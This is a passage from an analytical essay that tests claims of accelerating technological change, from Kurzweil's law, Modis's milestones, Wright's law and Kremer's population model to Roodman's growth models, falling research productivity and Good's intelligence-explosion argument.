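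Kurzweil's own later figures also fall below his curve. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. That is a doubling roughly every 16 months, but his 2001 formula predicts an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. His rate is higher than Epoch's partly because the two measure different things. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu compared many processors on the same kind of 32-bit arithmetic, while a series that follows the best machine of each period also includes gains from specialised chips and shorter number formats. Neither series shows the doubling time falling below a year. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), Kurzweil said that computing per dollar had improved a billionfold since his student days and would do so again within 25 years. At Epoch's rates, it would improve by between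 1,000 and 6,000 times in 25 years.

Kurzweil was too pessimistic about Moore's law. He wrote that it would end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide and photolithography, the printing of circuits with light, could get no finer. But around 2019 chipmakers brought a finer kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, into mass production. Progress has slowed, however. Nvidia's largest data-centre chips are all close to the maximum size that the equipment can print, so their transistor counts are a fair guide to density. They rose from 21 billion in 2017 to 104 billion per piece of silicon in 2024, doubling about every three years.

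The successor Kurzweil expected has not taken over either. He considered three-dimensional computing the obvious sixth paradigm, and his leading candidate was carbon nanotube circuits. The gains since 2001 have come mostly from silicon, with thousands of simple processors working in parallel and, more recently, with stacked memory. This could be called a new paradigm, but if almost any improvement counts as one, the claim that a new paradigm always arrives becomes hard to refute.

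The 2024 book also describes the law more narrowly. In 2001 it applied "to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". It now covers certain kinds of technology, chiefly information technologies, in which each advance makes the next easier to design. The dates of his forecasts have not changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of them, gives 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human being can, and 2045 for a billionfold increase in human intelligence through merging with machines. The 2029 forecast also depends on software, so it could still come true even though computing has fallen behind his curve.

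### Milestones and hindsight

The history of computers covers little more than a century, so in his 2005 book Kurzweil charts major events in the history of life and technology to show the same acceleration over billions of years. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. Cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, while the World Wide Web followed the personal computer by 14 years. The points lie close to a straight line.

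An obvious objection is that Kurzweil chose events that suited him. He anticipated this by combining fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and by using 28 clusters of events that the physicist Theodore Modis had extracted from such lists. Both sets of events followed the same trend line.

Modis was unimpressed by this use of his work. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he admits that only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. He also admits that one arrived without dates, so he supplied them himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that some of the data came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class.

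Hindsight is a deeper problem than any of these. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. If a compiler picks about as many events from the last ten years as from the ninety before that, and as many again from the nine hundred before those, the gaps between events will shrink in proportion to their age. Kurzweil's chart will then show a straight line even if the pace of change has been constant. Modis's 28 milestones look much like this. In 19 of the 27 gaps between them, the next milestone came after 40 to 60 per cent of the time remaining until 2000, the date he treats as the present. On such a chart the gaps shrink to nothing at whatever date the compiler calls the present. Using fifteen lists can cancel out the quirks of individual compilers, but it doesn't remove this bias, because all fifteen compilers looked back from roughly the same point in history.

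A real acceleration could produce the same line as hindsight, so the chart cannot distinguish the two. Modis raises hindsight only as devil's advocate, after somebody told him that Facebook deserved a place beside the Internet and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed.

A forecast is a better test because it cannot benefit from hindsight. Modis fitted an exponential curve and an S-curve to his milestones. The exponential curve put the next three in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with later ones arriving ever faster until they came every six days in 2022. The S-curve put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update written twenty years after his original forecast, Modis reports that none of the exponential curve's first three milestones appeared. That is his own judgment, and someone else might count the rise of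 deep learning in the 2010s. But world-changing events did not arrive every six days in 2022 on any reasonable count, so a simple extrapolation of the exponential milestone curve has failed.

### S-curves and the complexity brake

Modis's broader argument is that nature contains no lasting exponentials, only S-curves in their early stages. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, has this formula:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0)))

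M is the ceiling, t0 is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. Growth is proportional both to the level already reached and to the amount remaining below the ceiling, as with rabbits in a fenced field. At first the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Modis calculates that the two differ by 15 per cent when the process has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. He argues that a trend that still looks exponential and is just starting to transform society probably has about a sevenfold increase left, or at most fourteenfold, which he considers far too little for a singularity.

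Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve but thinks that a series of them continues indefinitely. Modis replies that such a series usually forms a larger S-curve. For instance, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left to find.

Modis is right that exponential growth must end, but he had no reliable way to tell when. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold from 2012, when Intel's latest server processor had about 3 billion. Nvidia's 104 billion is more than thirty times that. He also expected Internet use to level off at 72 per cent of Americans and, for the next decade, at 33 per cent of people outside the United States and the European Union. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online, according to the International Telecommunication Union. Fitting an S-curve too early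 can be as wrong as extending an exponential too far, because a distant ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Modis himself gives an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent for one of his estimates.

They agree less about the "knee" of the curve, the point at which Kurzweil thinks exponential growth becomes explosive. An exponential curve has no such point. Modis notes that the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes, and Kevin Kelly made a similar complaint in "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006) explained in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that by "singularity" he means something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can hardly see. This answers the charge that he predicts infinity, but it doesn't supply a date, because on an exponential curve every generation finds the future about equally hard to see.

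Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in 2011. They argued that faster hardware is not enough, because human-level AI also needs software, and science does not accelerate as hardware does. They predicted that researchers would run into a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more variation they find and the harder it becomes to understand.

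According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen saw three possible routes to the software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. He thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, commented that the argument was too qualitative to settle the question. A brake makes progress harder, but without measurements nobody can tell whether it will prevent a particular goal from being reached by a particular date.

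In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and had not engaged with the arguments of his book. He also argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as they feared, because the genome that specifies it contains relatively little information and the brain repeats the same patterns many times. This is a fair point about how much design a newborn brain contains, but even a short design may be very hard to work out from the finished brain.

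Kurzweil had called reverse engineering the brain the most compelling way to obtain the software, and in 2005 he expected a detailed understanding of all the brain's regions within two decades. Neuroscientists are still far from that, much as Allen and Greaves predicted. But engineers built capable language models without it by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, an approach both sides had treated as secondary. The complexity brake may be real in neuroscience and still have done little to slow AI.

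The AI researcher François Chollet makes a more general form of the objection. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argues that science as a whole advances only linearly, even though past results help current work and the number of scientists grows exponentially. If so, the feedback that Kurzweil describes exists, but rising difficulty offsets it.

### Does technology get cheaper with time or with production?

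Critics also suspect that Kurzweil picked technologies that suited his law. *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, a LessWrong post, quotes this charge and says it would be more useful if it named specific technologies. A good test needs a large sample that wasn't chosen to support the law, and a rival explanation.

The rival is older than Moore's law. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built reduced the labour needed for each one by about 20 per cent. Economists have since generalised this into Wright's law, in which costs depend on cumulative production. The generalised form of Moore's law makes them depend on time:

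Moore: cost = A × e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the cumulative number of units produced, while m and w measure how fast costs fall. If cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = e^(gt), Wright's formula becomes B × e^(−wgt). This is Moore's formula with m equal to w × g. So in an industry that grows steadily, the two laws fit equally well, and nobody can tell from the cost data which is true.

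In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware. They fitted several formulas to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted the rest. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law came very close, because production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially.

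These results support part of Kurzweil's claim. The costs of many technologies outside computing also fall exponentially, at rates steady enough to help with forecasting. But the rates differ greatly between technologies, and a simple exponential forecasts costs well without assuming that the rate of decline accelerates.

Whether costs depend on time or on cumulative production matters for autonomy. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts a product's cost by 20 per cent, that cumulative production has been doubling every two years, and that buyers then lose interest. If costs depend only on time, they still fall to about 33 per cent of their present level after ten years, whatever buyers do. If costs depend on cumulative production, they fall only to 62 per cent if factories keep producing at their current rate, and not at all if the factories close.

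In the first case, technology gets cheaper on schedule even if a society refuses to buy it, which comes close to technology being unstoppable. In the second, the pace depends on how much people buy. A government whose country made up a large enough share of the world market could hasten a technology by buying it early, or delay it by discouraging sales. The technology could still be undirected, since nobody would have to plan the industry's overall course. Wright's law also contains a feedback loop, in which lower costs increase sales and so reduce costs further, but this loop depends on purchases that people can decline to make.

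Peacetime data rarely separate the two laws, and they also make cause and effect hard to distinguish, because a product's low price may have caused its high sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, avoided both problems by studying American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered aircraft, ships and other equipment because they needed them, not because prices had fallen. Orders also rose and fell with the war, so cumulative production tracked the calendar less closely than in peacetime. Lafond and his colleagues attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to accumulated production experience and half to a trend over time.

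Wartime factories are an unusual sample, and the even split may not hold for chips or solar panels. Still, it counts against the idea that technology improves on a fixed schedule, since a large part of the improvement depended on how much people chose to build. The time trend includes everything besides a product's own output that changed over the same years, such as research, better materials and lessons from other industries. People did that work too, so the trend doesn't show that technology improved by itself. Moore's law was also partly a target that the chip industry planned around.

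Kurzweil doesn't deny that people make these choices, but he thinks competition leaves them little freedom. Firms that fall behind go out of business, as one of his competitors in speech recognition did. He wrote in 2001 that stopping the process would mean repealing capitalism.

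## Has technological change as a whole been speeding up?

Computing has improved faster than almost any other technology, so even consistent acceleration there would not show that technology in general is accelerating. Nobody can measure technology as a whole directly, so economists use substitutes. For most of history the best substitute is population, on the assumption that better tools and crops allowed more people to survive. For the last two centuries it is productivity, the output people get from a given amount of work and equipment. Population growth sped up enormously over ten thousand years and then slowed. Productivity growth in the richest countries has shown no lasting acceleration for more than a century.

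### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the long acceleration with a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The loop depends on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A field provides less food per person as more people share it, but inventing the plough took the same effort whether a thousand farmers adopted it or a million.

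In the simplest version of Kremer's model, the amount of land is fixed and two equations describe the economy:

Output = A × p^α

Growth rate of A = g × p

Here A is the level of technology, p is the population and g is each person's inventiveness. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra person on the same land adds less output than the last. Kremer then follows the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until it uses up any gain in food. When technology improves, population rises until income per person falls back to its old level. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people, so the population growth rate is 3 × g × p. Because this rate is proportional to population, the growth is hyperbolic.

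Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from a million years ago, when there were perhaps 125,000 early humans, to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then until AD 1, by 0.073 per cent a year until 1600, and by 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent when Kremer gave more weight to longer periods.

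Technology might also have accelerated because each advance made further advances easier, with population growth only a result. This is close to what Kurzweil's law describes, and Kremer tested it. He found that if the number of inventors had no effect, the growth rate of technology would have to rise about eightfold each time the level of technology doubled to reproduce the population record. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate came nowhere near rising eightfold. Kremer thinks it unlikely that technology built on itself until recently and then stopped, because modern inventors rely more than tinkerers did on systematic science, and therefore on earlier discoveries.

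The end of the last ice age provided another test. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If all four regions started with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. Kremer compared them at about the time of Columbus:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
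|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The regions' technology ranked in the same order as their size. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers who had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which Tasmanians lacked. Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools, so a small population can lose technology it once had. Four regions would fall into this order by chance 1 time in 24.

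Four regions are a very small sample, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia, for instance, had many more large animals that people could domesticate. Kremer also counted sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World, although the Sahara allowed little contact. The exact formula fit less well than the ranking. To match the Old World's density, Kremer had to assume that people were about six times as inventive as his long-run data implied, and even then the model predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas. The test is decent evidence that larger populations invent more, but poor evidence that the growth rate rises in exact proportion to population.

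### The doomsday formula

Three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois had already noticed the hyperbolic pattern. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

Population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. Biologists usually assume that animals compete harder as they become more crowded, which slows population growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that because people can communicate, a larger population might cooperate better against nature and grow faster. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and used the equation to attract attention.

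The table compares the formula with what happened. Its growth rates follow from the slope of the curve.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth in formula (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14 | 1.0 |

For the start of 2026, the formula gave a population of more than 200 billion, but the actual population was about 8.3 billion. The formula had nevertheless worked surprisingly well for a generation. Willms calculates in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

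The mechanism behind the formula had failed long before then. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and had halved by the time he wrote. Total population didn't fall below the formula's prediction until the 1990s because it had grown faster than predicted in the 1960s. So a curve can keep matching a total for decades after the process that produced the total has changed, and the growth rate shows the change sooner.

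Kremer's full model explains the change. Population cannot respond instantly to better technology, because people can raise only so many children. As technological progress sped up, it eventually outpaced population growth, and income per person began to rise. At low incomes, extra income helps more children survive. At higher incomes, parents' time becomes more valuable, children stay in school longer, and families choose to have fewer of them. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1960s and now have about 2.3. The loop therefore no longer runs from more output to faster population growth.

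Von Foerster and his colleagues thought society would need a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to hold population steady. Some governments did try to reduce births, China's most harshly. But fertility also fell in countries without such policies, through the separate decisions of hundreds of millions of families. The loop was undirected but not unstoppable, and it broke down largely without deliberate control.

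### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes history as three long periods of steady exponential growth, called hunting, farming and industry, rather than as the one continuous acceleration of a hyperbolic curve. In each period world output grew by a factor of a few hundred, and each period's growth was about a hundred times as fast as the last. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with output doubling in days. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he forecasts an economy that doubles every month or faster, after a transition of less than five years.

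That forecast extrapolates from only two transitions, to farming and to industry. Recent growth also fits Hanson's model poorly. When he wrote *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, world output was doubling about every fifteen years, and he thought the move to industry was still under way and would eventually cut the doubling time to about six years. But output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman's figures.

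Roodman tried to estimate the continuous version properly. Earlier authors had drawn a curve through the data and treated everything else as error. But history has lasting shocks, since a plague that delays an invention also delays whatever depends on it. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore built randomness into the growth process, using mathematics that economists had developed to price financial options. Apart from random shocks and a small constant, the model has this form:

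Growth rate of output = s × (output)^B

Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. Using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman put B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories, and actual output mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles, which is a close fit.

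Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible, but in the fitted model it was practically certain, with a median date of 2047. He takes this as a sign that the model omits something that will matter at very high growth rates, such as natural resources, and not as a literal forecast. He shows that adding natural resources can turn the explosion into a collapse. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) similarly defends hyperbolic formulas, arguing that they can describe the early part of a process well even if it later levels off.

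The model fits less well than it first appears. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and checked its forecast for that date. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, so the nineteenth century looks more like a jump than a continuation of the earlier trend. Output since 1990 was consistently low relative to the forecasts. The model also fails badly on output per person, which is a better guide to technology than total output. When Roodman fitted it to income per person in the world, or in France, which he used to represent the leading economies, the typical simulated history reached infinity before 6600 BC. Much of the model's success with total output therefore comes from population.

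Both accounts rely on ancient figures that may be too poor to decide between them. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all took most of their early population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they hadn't just pulled numbers out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." Some economic historians consider any statistical result based on the atlas unreliable, partly because McEvedy and Jones often inferred population from their own view of how an economy was doing. Estimates of early output are not much help as an independent check, because scholars generally assume that ancient people lived near subsistence and multiply that income by the population.

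Kremer's appendix shows how much the choice of source matters. McEvedy and Jones put world population at 170 million in AD 1 and 265 million in 1000, which is growth of 0.044 per cent a year. The midpoints of the demographer John Durand's estimates are 300 million and 310 million, or 0.003 per cent a year. If population was about 4 million in 10,000 BC, it grew by roughly 0.04 per cent a year up to AD 1 on either set of figures. McEvedy and Jones's figures fit a gentle acceleration. On Durand's, average growth over the next thousand years was more than 90 per cent lower, which looks more like the end of a boom caused by farming.

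Roodman checked whether errors in the early data could change his result. When he cut the oldest figures by almost two-thirds and reduced later ones by progressively less, the median date at which his model reaches infinity moved only from 2047 to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way moved it to 2043. But this test shifts all the early figures in one direction and keeps the curve smooth, so it cannot show whether growth came in jumps. In the comments on the sceptical essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal argument.

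Nobody seriously disputes that growth is much faster now than in ancient times, but the data don't settle whether it ever had a general tendency to accelerate. In the smooth account, an economy generally grows faster as it gets larger, whereas in Hanson's, the growth rate can stay constant for thousands of years, and each change of mode needs its own explanation.

The data for the last few decades are much better, and they don't show continued acceleration. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the time of Christ. The first doubling took about 1,000 years, and later ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, ending in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that had already taken longer by the time of the post. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen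 far behind the long-run trend.

### More researchers for the same growth

Keeping technology improving also takes more research than it used to. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, and they define research productivity as growth per researcher. In the American economy as a whole, that number rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, so growth fell by a little under half.

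The 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed to double chip density means that research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, at a fairly steady rate, but research to improve corn and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new types of drug that American regulators approved per unit of effort fell to a fifth of its earlier level, so total approvals less than doubled.

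Part of the decline comes from measuring progress in percentages. If a plant breeder adds one bushel per acre every year, that bushel becomes a smaller percentage of the total as yields rise, so the breeder's measured productivity falls even though the work is going just as well. Crop yields only doubled, so this effect can explain a halving of research productivity but not a much larger fall. The effect is far larger for chips, because density has multiplied so many times that each researcher now adds many more transistors in absolute terms than in 1971. But acceleration is about growth rates, so percentages are the relevant measure here. The drug figures avoid the problem because they count new drugs directly, although they treat minor and major drugs as equal.

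Another objection is that researchers exhaust old fields and then move to new ones, much as Kurzweil's successive paradigms replace one another, so looking at corn or chips alone would miss the gains from new fields. But the figures for the whole economy include new fields and also show a steep decline, so the new fields have not been productive enough to make up for the decline in old ones.

Official productivity statistics show no acceleration either. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 2.8 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973. Growth was 2.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007, helped by computers and the Internet, then 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, and about 1.8 per cent from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024. The annualised rate passed 4 per cent in two quarters of 2025, but quarterly figures swing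 widely and the Bureau often revises them.

These statistics could be missing a real acceleration, because search engines and free software provide large benefits that barely count as output. The economist Chad Syverson examined this explanation in 2017. If unmeasured digital benefits were hiding growth, the productivity slowdown should have been larger where people made or used more information technology. He found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, but the slowdown was no larger where information technology was more important.

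### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed about 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents to see whether the discoveries themselves are changing. They treated a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on, since this suggests that it replaced that work. Scores run from −1 to 1. If ten later papers cite a paper, its sources or both, and four cite only the paper, three cite both and three cite only the sources, the paper's score is (4 − 3)/10, or 0.1.

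Average disruption scores for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field of science. For patents they fell by between 79 and 92 per cent from 1980 to 2010, depending on the field. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents hardly changed, but the total number grew enormously, so on these figures disruptive work became a smaller share of the total. This fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that the same progress now takes more research.

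In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues traced most of the fall to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't record later papers as citing that paper's sources, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Most of the original documents behind these entries did contain references. Such entries were common among older works and became rarer as record-keeping improved, which pulled the average down. A plotting error had also removed them from the charts of the score distribution, although they stayed in the averages. Holst and his colleagues found the same decline even when they shuffled the citations at random.

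Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after excluding works without references. So there may well be some decline, but the original figures of 90 per cent or more are not safe to use. The evidence that research is getting harder does not depend on those figures, because Bloom and colleagues measured crop yields, chips and drugs rather than citations.

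### Why growth stopped accelerating

World output accelerated over ten thousand years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at about the same rate for the last 150 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that falling fertility explains the difference. Before fertility fell, people could turn extra output into more of everything that production needs, including more people. Afterwards they could still build more machines, but rising income no longer made the number of inventors grow faster.

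The post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains why growth becomes steady when output no longer raises population and ideas keep getting harder to find. While output raised population, the number of researchers could grow faster and faster, and so could technology. Once that link broke, the growth of the research workforce limited how fast technology could grow, so these models never predicted that the growth rate would keep rising after 1880.

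Growth stayed steady even as American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, because research effort grew several times faster than the population. It has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4 per cent a year, because a rising share of workers went into research. That share cannot rise for ever, and if it stops rising while population growth continues to slow, these models predict that technological change will slow too.

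Roodman is less sure that the acceleration is over. He points out that standard economic models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input grows at a constant rate. If every input can respond to output, the models easily produce acceleration. Earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and this one could be a pause of a century or so. He also notes that growth can accelerate even as research productivity falls, if the resources going into research grow fast enough to outweigh the decline.

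The earlier slowdowns are not quite comparable, however. After the Black Death, better harvests still led to larger populations, so the loop could start again. Today higher incomes generally go with smaller families, and research effort has grown at a fairly steady rate instead of an increasing one. Self-sustaining acceleration would require technology to speed up even when the number of people working on it stays fixed, and nothing in the long record shows this happening. Past acceleration depended on output creating more inventors, and it could resume if something else, such as AI labour, took the place of those additional inventors.

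## How does the view of technology as an optimiser lead to recursive self-improvement?

Several writers describe natural selection as the first process on Earth to produce good designs, human thought as a much faster one, and AI as possibly faster still. This gives them a more general reason to expect AI to speed up technology than a larger supply of inventors would.

The view of technology as an optimiser covers several related arguments. Kurzweil and Kelly think technology carries on what evolution began. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a succession of different optimisers and expects the next one to break with the past. Nick Land, a British philosopher, treats capitalism and technology as one system with a direction of its own. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't use history.

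### What makes something an optimiser

An optimisation process reliably moves a system towards a narrow set of outcomes that rank high on some criterion, whether or not anyone intends it. Yudkowsky developed this idea in a series of blog posts in 2008, using a car as one example. If you shuffled a car's parts at random, you would almost never get anything that could carry a passenger. So few of the possible arrangements work that something must have steered the parts into one that does. In the car's case this was an engineer, but natural selection can do the same, as it did in producing cats.

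Someone who recognises an optimiser can predict the outcome without predicting the steps, which Yudkowsky compares to riding to the airport with a friend who knows the city. Similarly, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could expect it to win without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

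The definition is useful only if someone can state the criterion before looking at the results. Otherwise every process, even a landslide, would count as an optimiser, because one could define its goal as whatever it did.

### From natural selection to AI

The table follows Yudkowsky's sequence.

| Optimiser | What it favours | How fast it works | Whether it can alter itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes that leave more copies | Hundreds of generations for one useful mutation to spread | Rarely, as when sexual reproduction evolved |
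| Animal brains | Actions that bring food, safety and mates | Seconds to a lifetime, but most learning dies with the animal | They learn, but can't redesign how they learn |
| Human culture and technology | Whatever people want or will pay for | Hours to design something, years or centuries for it to spread | People improve their methods, but not the basic design of the brain |
| AI that designs AI | Whatever its training and its users reward | Unknown | In principle, it can alter all its software |

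Natural selection is much slower than human design. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interlocking parts in a day. In population genetics, a mutation that gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring than average has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 × ln(N)/s generations if it does. For a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 100,000, the chance of failure is 94 per cent, and success would take 768 generations, or about 19,000 years at 25 years per human generation.

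Natural selection mostly changes organisms, not the way selection itself works. Sexual reproduction is one of the few exceptions, because it can combine useful mutations from separate ancestors. Brains work much faster than selection, but even after a thousand generations, beavers understand dams no better. People overcame this limit by using language and writing to pass on what they learned. They have also improved their methods of thinking, above all through science, but their brains are still much like those of the first farmers.

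Yudkowsky concluded in 2008 that whatever did the optimising had so far stayed almost entirely fixed, however fast its products improved. By contrast, an AI that understood its own software and could rewrite it could change every part of its own thinking, though its hardware and the laws of physics would still constrain it.

Critics replied at the time that human thinking is less fixed than this suggests. An engineer with a computer, a library and forty colleagues can solve problems that no unaided brain could, and engineers made the computer. By that standard, people have been improving their own thinking for thousands of years. Yudkowsky considered such aids less fundamental than the brain that uses them, since nobody can turn a chimpanzee into a scientist by telling it to do experiments. The chimpanzee example is good evidence that a better brain can matter more than a better method, but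 not that an AI could easily find out how to give itself one.

The sequence is also a poor basis for extrapolation, because it contains only three transitions and Yudkowsky picked them with hindsight, as the compilers of Kurzweil's milestones did. The optimisers do not share a single aim either. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, yet people use contraception. The search has become faster and broader from one optimiser to the next, but nothing guarantees that a new optimiser will serve the aims of the one that produced it.

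Present AI systems only partly belong in the bottom row, because human brains are still part of the optimiser. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes direct self-improvement, in which a system makes all the changes to itself, from indirect self-improvement, in which people use improving tools to build better AI. AI laboratories now use their models to write much of the code for new ones. But according to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, the models seldom come up with great research ideas, and researchers still have to persuade managers to give their experiments computing power.

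### Good's argument, step by step

Good's argument avoids these difficulties because it starts from a hypothetical machine:

1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each new machine would be a better designer than the last, so the process would repeat.
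5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Ord points out that Good only implies the repetition. Part of Good's conclusion is already in his first premise, because a machine that far surpasses everybody has left people behind before it designs anything. The argument still has to establish the explosion, which doesn't follow if improvements get harder to find.

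Suppose the first machine designs a second that is 10 per cent more capable, the second designs a third that is 5 per cent more capable, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is more capable than the last, but none will be more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first. If every gain were instead 10 per cent, fifty rounds of design would produce a machine 117 times as capable as the first.

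In ordinary software, the gains from self-improvement can run out quickly. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and programmers can apply it to itself. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass makes the compiler perhaps 20 per cent more efficient, the second adds 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The optimised compiler makes the same improvements faster, but it can't make new kinds of improvement.

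Yudkowsky states the pessimists' case more generally. In many search problems, each further improvement takes several times as much work as the one before, so the gain grows only with the logarithm of the work. With natural logarithms, a million units of work would yield a gain of 13.8 units. If the machine then added those 13.8 units to its work, its gain would rise by about one part in a million.

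In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the premise that Good's argument lacks. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that is true, a machine even slightly more intelligent than its designers leads to superintelligence after enough generations. Nobody has shown this, and the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured is a reason to doubt it. The thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes. If each 10 per cent gain took two years, capability would grow by only about 5 per cent a year.

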